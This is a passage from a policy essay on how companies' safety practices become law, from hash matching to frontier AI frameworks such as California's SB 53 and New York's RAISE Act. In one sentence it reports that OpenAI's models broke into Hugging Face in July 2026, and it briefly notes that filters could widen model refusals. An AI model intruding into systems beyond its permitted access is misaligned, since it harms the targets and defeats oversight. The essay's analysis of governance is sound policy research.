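Experts do not yet agree on how much testing is enough, so companies would learn what the duty meant only when a court ruled, perhaps years after a release. Governor Hochul objected to the original RAISE Act on similar grounds. A court could also treat a company's ambitious promise as an admission of what was reasonable, which gives companies some reason to promise less. ARI suggests letting an agency turn good industry practices into formal minimum standards, which would reduce both problems if the agency had the necessary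 expertise. Reasonableness duties are common elsewhere in law, including in negligence cases about new products, so uncertainty is a reason to write the duty carefully but not a decisive reason to avoid it.

California may soon go further. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports a proposal by Bonta and a state senator to slow AI development with "speed limits".

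### Challenges in court and in Congress

Elon Musk's company xAI has already sued over a related California law, which requires companies to disclose information about the data they train generative AI on. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". That argument is weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets.

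A free speech challenge to SB 53 could rely on the ruling that struck down most of California's category reports for social media. A company might argue that the state is forcing it to voice opinions about speculative dangers. California would answer that the reports concern the company's own product and tests, and that the company chooses the thresholds. California's argument is stronger, because SB 53 does not ask a company to judge other people's speech.

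Federal law is a larger threat to state AI laws. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to override those laws through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the proposal out of the bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in 2026 the draft Great American AI Act revived the idea of a federal override.

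SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. It also lets California accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, provided the federal one is at least as strict. A company that chooses this option and then fails to meet the federal standard violates SB 53.

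## What the cases share, where they differ, and the risks for AI safety policy

In most of the cases below, companies supplied a working procedure and legislators took the definition of the harm from somewhere else.

| Case | Who supplied the term or definition | Who began the practice | Route into law | What changed on the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child abuse images | Congress; victims' groups favour "CSAM" | Microsoft and other companies, with NCMEC | Permitting in the US and EU, mandating in Britain | Matching became a duty in Britain |
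| Intimate images | Campaigners and earlier statutes | Companies that took removal requests | Mandating | A 48-hour limit, in a form modelled on copyright law |
| Terrorist content | EU criminal law | Companies (shared hashes) and police (referrals) | Partly mandating | A one-hour limit for official orders; no duty to assess referrals |
| Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Facebook | Facebook | Copying in Singapore; pointing in the EU, through a code | Singapore's definition is wider than Meta's |
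| Trusted flaggers | YouTube | YouTube | Copying the name, mandating the priority | Regulators award the status |
| Film and game ratings | Trade bodies | Trade bodies | Pointing | American courts struck the laws down |
| Terms of service | Each company; US states chose the topics for reports | Companies | Pointing in Britain, mandating in US states | California gave up its category reports; New York kept them |
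| AI-made sexual images | EU criminal and data protection law | AI companies that pledged safeguards | Partly mandating | A pledge without penalties became a ban with fines |
| Companion chatbots | Existing federal and state law | Companies that showed helplines and reminders | Mandating | People whom a violation injures can sue |
| Limits on military AI | Defence directives and surveillance law | Anthropic, in its contract terms | None yet; a Senate bill would mandate them | The duty would fall on the government |
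| Frontier safety frameworks | Legislators, for "catastrophic risk" | Anthropic and others, building on METR's work | Mandating and pointing | Much lower harm figures, and no duty to hold back an unsafe model |

### Procedures travel further than definitions

In six of the eleven cases, legislators took a procedure from companies but wrote the definition of the harm themselves or took it from older law. These cases are child abuse images, intimate images, terrorist content, AI-made sexual images, companion chatbots and frontier frameworks. Only Singapore's law on coordinated inauthentic behaviour and the American laws on film and game ratings took a definition of harm from industry, and courts struck down the ratings laws. These counts are a poor guide to how often legislatures borrow from companies in general, because people tend to notice a case only when the law resembles a company's rule.

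Company procedures pass into law easily because they work with any definition. Hash-matching software, for example, works the same way on a list of abuse images as on a list of stolen nude photographs. A definition determines who pays a fine or goes to prison, so legislators have strong reasons, some constitutional, to write it themselves. Procedures are also easier to defend in committee. If one company already removes reported images within two days, its competitors cannot easily argue that a two-day deadline is impossible.

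Company definitions can still acquire legal force when a law refers to them, as SB 53 does with developers' own thresholds. This gives companies more power than Singapore gave Facebook by copying its phrase into law, because a developer can rewrite its thresholds after the law passes.

Courts sometimes adopt a term that the statute does not use. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (2026), the court explained that it used "CSAM" because victims' organisations, law enforcement and technology companies prefer it. One of the three judges kept "child pornography" in a separate opinion.

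Comparing only statutes with company policies would miss government influence that leaves no text, such as European police referrals. Gorwa (2024), in *The Politics of Platform Regulation*, sorts governments' strategies into contesting, collaborating and convincing. A government that contests company practice adds new rules on top of it, as the EU did with trusted flaggers. A government that tries to convince companies works through personal contacts and complaint channels, much as the police do with referrals.

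### How AI frameworks differ from the platform cases

Platforms wrote their rules about things that happened every day. Reviewers could test a rule on real posts, and researchers could alter photographs and count how many PhotoDNA missed. Frontier frameworks mostly concern harms that have not happened. Nobody can calculate how often a threshold for biological weapons lets a dangerous model through, because there are no known attacks to count. Cyberattacks are now an exception, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

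Few companies write frontier frameworks, and CSIS notes that voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent while the rules took shape. A legislator comparing platforms' rules would have found many conflicting taxonomies and could see that each one was a choice. Frontier frameworks resemble one another much more closely, so their shared categories are easier to mistake for facts about the technology.

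Legislators also had no existing crime to build on. Making a biological weapon is illegal almost everywhere, but releasing a model that might help someone make one is not, and no earlier statute defined how much help is too much. The state laws therefore use round-number thresholds, such as 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage.

The tests in AI safety policies also change quickly. Anthropic published four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and May 2026, whereas American companies still sort abuse images with the help of factors that a California court listed in 1986.

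Finally, a platform's rules mainly bind its users, while a safety framework binds the company that writes it. Facebook lost little by banning threats in strict terms, but an AI developer that sets a strict threshold may have to delay its own product.

### Definitions that suit their authors

A company that assesses its own risks can choose terms that make the results look acceptable. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess their systemic risks every year. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, examined social media platforms' reports and found that very few define "systemic risk". X described many of the harms on its service as extensions of offline risks and stressed that bad actors misuse every platform. Watolla objects that this shifts responsibility away from the service, although the DSA is concerned with how a service's own design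 contributes to harm.

The platforms' scales also differ. Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and Meta and TikTok on five, while Google used no scale. Meta rated the risk of child abuse images on Facebook at level 5 before its safeguards and level 2 after them. An outsider cannot compare that 2 with Pinterest's "low". Meta also designed both the scale and the safeguards.

AI developers have the same freedom to interpret their own rules. When a watchdog accused OpenAI of releasing a model without the safeguards its framework required, the company defended itself with its own reading of a clause it admitted was ambiguous.

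Companies do not always choose the narrow option, though. Meta added a category for deceptive and misleading behaviour, such as fraud, to the risk areas that the DSA lists. Legislators also rejected the AI companies' idea of a catastrophe as involving thousands of deaths. The danger is therefore much greater where a law refers to a company's definition than where the legislature writes its own.

### Early concepts fixed in statute

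A company can revise its policy quickly, but a statute that borrows from the policy does not change with it. Singapore's law keeps an early, broad meaning of "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" that could cover genuine accounts, whereas Meta's definition now requires false identities.

New York narrowly avoided a similar problem. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered "distilled" models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs, if training them cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks the drafters were probably responding to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. But the rule would not have covered an equally dangerous small model made with another technique. The final text does not mention distillation.

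The threshold of 10²⁶ operations survived, but it could become too low or too high. Models above it might run for months without a serious incident, as CSIS points out, and better methods might give much smaller models the same abilities.

Letting companies set the thresholds avoids this problem, but the companies can then weaken those thresholds. Anthropic's promise to pause was in a voluntary document, and the company removed the promise. If it had been in a statute, only the legislature could have removed it. An outdated legal definition at least stays in force until somebody argues in public for changing it.

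### Harms that companies left out

Legislators who start from the companies' list of risks are likely to spend most of their time on the risks it includes. Companies have a commercial reason to leave out some harms, such as compulsive chatbot use, because compulsive users are loyal customers. Terrorist misuse is easier for them to list because someone else is plainly at fault.

*Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI policy overlooks addiction and deskilling (the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI). It links current safety priorities to company-led initiatives and technical research. The AIR 2024 comparison found a similar gap, since none of the company policies it covered mentioned harm to workers' rights. The American frontier laws also leave out large-scale manipulation, which the EU's code of practice includes.

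Public lists have gaps as well. The industry's terrorism database missed the Christchurch video because it relied on the UN's sanctions list. Legislatures can also deal with an omitted harm in a separate law. California's SB 53 does not address self-harm, but the state's rules on companion chatbots, enacted within weeks of SB 53, do.

Those chatbot rules followed a bereaved mother's lawsuit and considerable public attention. Deskilling has no comparable victims, because it happens slowly and few people could prove it happened to them. Omissions like this one are the most likely to last, because nobody campaigns about them.

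### Scope that grows

Once a company has software that matches uploads against a list, adding another list costs little. Companies used hash matching first for child abuse images, then for terrorist material, then for intimate images. British regulation moved faster. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) extended matching from child abuse images to intimate images fourteen months after the regulator's first codes took effect, and the change is expected to apply from autumn 2026.

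This kind of growth is easy to defend. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) notes that the Online Safety Act had already made it a crime to share such images without consent. Ofcom also consulted on the change, which had to go through Parliament. No legislature had a say when the industry's terrorism database widened its criteria. Citron's worry about censorship creep applies much more to a list that a private body can extend on its own than to one extended through a public process.

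AI frameworks have both widened and narrowed in scope so far. Google DeepMind added a threshold for large-scale manipulation, while the RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing high-risk models. Changes to the filters inside AI products are harder to track. A company could extend a filter on weapons requests to almost any subject, and outsiders would notice only that the model had begun to refuse requests on that subject.

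### Private decisions without appeal

When a law relies on a company's judgement, the people affected may have nobody to appeal to. The Take It Down Act does not require a platform to hear the person whose post it removes. Appeals matter because in the EU, where the DSA guarantees them, platforms reverse many of the decisions that users contest.

This problem is harder to see with AI companies. OpenAI customers can appeal a suspension, but when a model refuses a request, the user usually gets no formal decision to contest. The people most affected by frontier frameworks are not customers. If a developer decides that a new model falls below its threshold for biological weapons, the public bears the risk of a mistake. Under SB 53, outsiders can complain, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

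The need for speed or secrecy justifies restricting appeals and other reviews, but not eliminating them. An intimate image can spread while a platform hears the poster's side, but the platform can hide the image during the appeal. Publishing the details of a weapons test could help someone build the weapon, but an independent evaluator can read the test report in confidence.

### Regulatory capture

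*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual explanation for regulatory capture, that an industry group has more money and a stronger interest in a particular bill than a large, scattered public does. Capture is more likely when innovation is fast, resources are concentrated and companies know more than their regulators, and all three are true of AI.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied the hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry and used their accounts of AI's effects to argue for particular kinds of regulation.

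Critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture in two opposite ways. Safety advocates think the companies weaken the rules, while David Sacks and others suspect that the largest companies want strict rules to keep out smaller competitors. OpenAI's open support for licensing in 2023, which CSIS recalls, is consistent with Sacks's suspicion. The state laws that followed are harder to reconcile with it. Their main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so they cost start-ups almost nothing, and legislators removed the more expensive requirements from California's and New York's bills during negotiation.

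The main reply to the capture argument is that companies can be heard without controlling the outcome. Congress has passed no frontier AI law since those hearings, and campaigners drafted or sponsored several of the laws in the table, including SB 53 and many state laws on intimate images. Gorwa explains platform regulation largely through each country's ordinary politics, such as the timing of elections, determined individuals and the quirks of legislative procedure. Two of the cases fit this explanation. SB 1047 failed because one governor vetoed it, and the EU's exemption for scanning messages survived because its opponents in Parliament were 47 votes short.

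On balance, companies have been better at getting clauses removed than at getting their own wording enacted. Campaigners are right to worry about this influence, but it is misleading to say that the companies wrote the law.

### The case for borrowing from companies

A practice that companies already follow is known to be feasible, and it spreads quickly once a regulator adopts it. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* explains that some measures work by "codifying things that some of the providers are already doing" and making other high-risk services follow. Parliament had given Ofcom 18 months for its first two phases of work, and the legal duties could not start until the codes were in force. Ofcom therefore published most of the measures roughly as it had first proposed them and left several newer ideas for later. Waiting for a more ambitious set would have delayed enforceable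 protection for users.

Borrowing also helps company employees who want stricter rules. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies of AI companies' staff, found that employees who work on responsible AI often use existing or expected regulation to win money and support from their managers. A law that requires the safety work they already do makes their budget harder to cut.

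The weakness of this argument is that a company may have shown that a practice is feasible without showing that it works. Frontier frameworks have existed since 2023, but nobody can say whether they have prevented a catastrophe. Some companies have also not followed their own commitments closely. CSIS cites a tracker from the watchdog Midas Project, which graded companies on the promises they made in Seoul. Anthropic got a B-minus, and the other leading developers got a C or worse.

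### Legal endogeneity

Company practice can also shape a law after it passes, without any lobbying. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, called this process legal endogeneity. It means that the organisations a law governs come to determine what the law means. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law’s False Promise*, describes how it works:

1. A legislature passes a law that leaves a lot unclear.
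2. Compliance staff inside companies decide what it requires, usually with an eye to avoiding legal risk.
3. They set up policies, training, checklists and paper trails.
4. Other companies do the same, until these structures look like the normal way to comply.
5. Judges and regulators accept the structures as compliance, whether or not they achieve what the law was for.

Edelman developed the theory from workplace discrimination. Suppose an employee sues for harassment and the employer produces an anti-harassment policy and a grievance procedure. If the judge infers from these documents that the employer does not discriminate, without asking whether anyone has ever won a grievance, the judge has let the employer define the law through its own paperwork. *When Organizations Rule* tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly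 deferred in this way.

Waldman finds the same process in privacy law, drawing on interviews, product demonstrations and industry literature. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics professionals in industry, concludes that AI policy is also subject to the process. *Let's Talk* (2019), an essay applying Edelman's work to financial regulation, identifies three conditions that encourage it: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries such as compliance staff.

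### Hash matches in court

American judges have had to decide whether a match by a company's hashing software counts as a search the company has already completed, so that police can open the file without a warrant. Courts have not become more willing to accept this procedure over time, although they should have if the theory applied. Appeals courts accepted it in 2018 and 2020 and rejected it in 2021 and 2024. In 2026, the Fourth Circuit rejected it and the Eleventh accepted it, so the count is now three to three.

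*CA11*, a post on a Fourth Amendment blog, quotes the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning in *United States v. Brillhart*. A Google employee had already viewed and classified the original image, so the software only saved a second person from having to confirm the result. The court was satisfied that an officer who opened the file would learn nothing else significant.

Three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit considered a harder version of the question in *Johnson*. Google's video software also flags partial matches and slightly altered copies, so nobody could be sure that the files were identical to ones a person had viewed. A detective had opened three or four of about 220 files without a warrant. A prosecutor told him to apply for one, but the magistrate judge refused, reasoning that Google's earlier review made a warrant unnecessary. The appeals court was doubtful but did not settle the question.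 It assumed that the detective had needed a warrant but upheld the conviction, partly because he later relied in good faith on the magistrate's advice.

The magistrate's refusal is close to what Edelman describes. The appeals courts behaved differently. Even those that accepted the match did so because they were persuaded it was accurate, and the Second Circuit also rejected the government's argument that Google's terms of service removed the need for a warrant. The difference may be that a criminal defendant has a lawyer whose job is to attack the company's procedure, while a regulator reading a compliance report often hears only from the company.

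### Ofcom's codes

The theory fits Ofcom better. The Online Safety Act asks companies for "proportionate" steps, which leaves a lot unclear, and Ofcom has filled some of the gaps with what companies already do. The OSA Network (2024), which brings together British campaigners on the Act, complained that Ofcom seemed to favour evidence from industry, such as companies' "best practice", and set a very high bar for other evidence. A regulator can develop this preference without bad faith, because measures that a company already uses come with cost data that new ideas lack.

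Because following the codes counts as complying with the law, several campaign groups objected that a company could follow them and safely ignore other risks it had found on its service. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, warned that large platforms could even scale back their existing measures.

Ofcom answered that Parliament had created this safe harbour and Ofcom could not remove it. It said it also could not recommend that companies deal with every risk, because nobody could say in advance what that would involve or whether it was proportionate. It strengthened its governance rules so that companies track the risks that remain after following the codes, and it promised to raise its standards over time. Ofcom has partly kept that promise with its new measure on intimate images. But the safe harbour does not prevent a company from dropping a protection that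 the codes do not mention.

British regulation therefore depends on company practice, as Edelman would expect, but that practice is often good. Hash matching blocks uploads of known illegal material, and a regulator can check whether a company does it. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, argues more generally that managers' reworking of a law is not always harmful. The measures closest to the symbolic compliance Edelman describes are those on internal reporting and accountability, which a company could carry out in full without making anyone safer.

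Frontier AI laws consist largely of such measures. They require documents, reports and reviews but set no standard for results, and the developer's own staff decide what most of the terms mean. All three conditions for legal endogeneity are present, more strongly than in Britain. No court has yet interpreted one of these laws, so it is too early to say whether judges will defer.

### Design choices that answer these risks

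The best protection against outdated or self-serving definitions is to put the harm itself in the statute and let an agency update the technical tests. The EU's AI Office can already designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as posing a systemic risk. California dropped a different approach, in which the attorney general would report to the legislature. CSIS describes that approach as slower but more democratic. A legislature could combine the two by letting an agency's changes take effect immediately but expire unless the legislature confirms them. The agency would still need staff who understand frontier models, and a government hostile to the law could use the same power to loosen the tests.

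Laws can also name the result without prescribing the tool. According to a written statement to the British Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), platforms are expected to match intimate images with perceptual hashing "or demonstrably equivalent tools", so a better method would not require a new code. Ofcom says it is less likely to prescribe a specific measure where the technology is still changing, which is a good rule for AI. A law could require a developer to show whether its model gives a novice substantial help with a weapon, without specifying the test. But looser wording leaves compliance staff more to interpret, so this approach works only if the developer also has to publish evidence that its chosen test can detect the danger.

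Safe harbours need more careful design than Parliament gave them. A law could treat compliance with a code as strong evidence that a company has done enough, but let a regulator rebut it by showing that the company ignored a serious risk it knew about. It could also withhold the protection from companies that drop existing safeguards without a good reason. Companies would lose some certainty, but that seems better than rewarding them for doing less.

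Regulators should test company practices early and be cautious about approving them. The EU's board of national regulators listed platforms' safety measures in its first yearly report on systemic risks, but declined to call them best or even good practices. Watolla criticises the board for this, because under the DSA it is supposed to identify best practices and it did not evaluate anything. The board's caution had some value, since its approval could have turned a company's habit into a legal standard. But if nobody evaluates the measures, the companies' own account is the only one available. Watolla also notes that the board described its company sources in detail but gave only a brief overview of those from researchers and campaigners. Publishing the full list of sources would show whose evidence is missing, and would be an easy way to find harms that companies left out.

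*Soft Law, Hard Risks?*, a paper from the European think tank interface, warns that codes under the DSA are voluntary in form but can have legal consequences in practice. Voluntary codes therefore need clear limits, so that a company that signs one knows what will happen if it breaks the code, and the public knows who can add to it.

Appeals are the least developed of these safeguards in AI law. Audits will show a state whether a developer followed its own framework, but they happen only once a year and don't assess whether the threshold was sensible. A legislature could give accredited outside evaluators the right to challenge a developer's finding that a model falls below its threshold, and to see the test results confidentially before the model's release.
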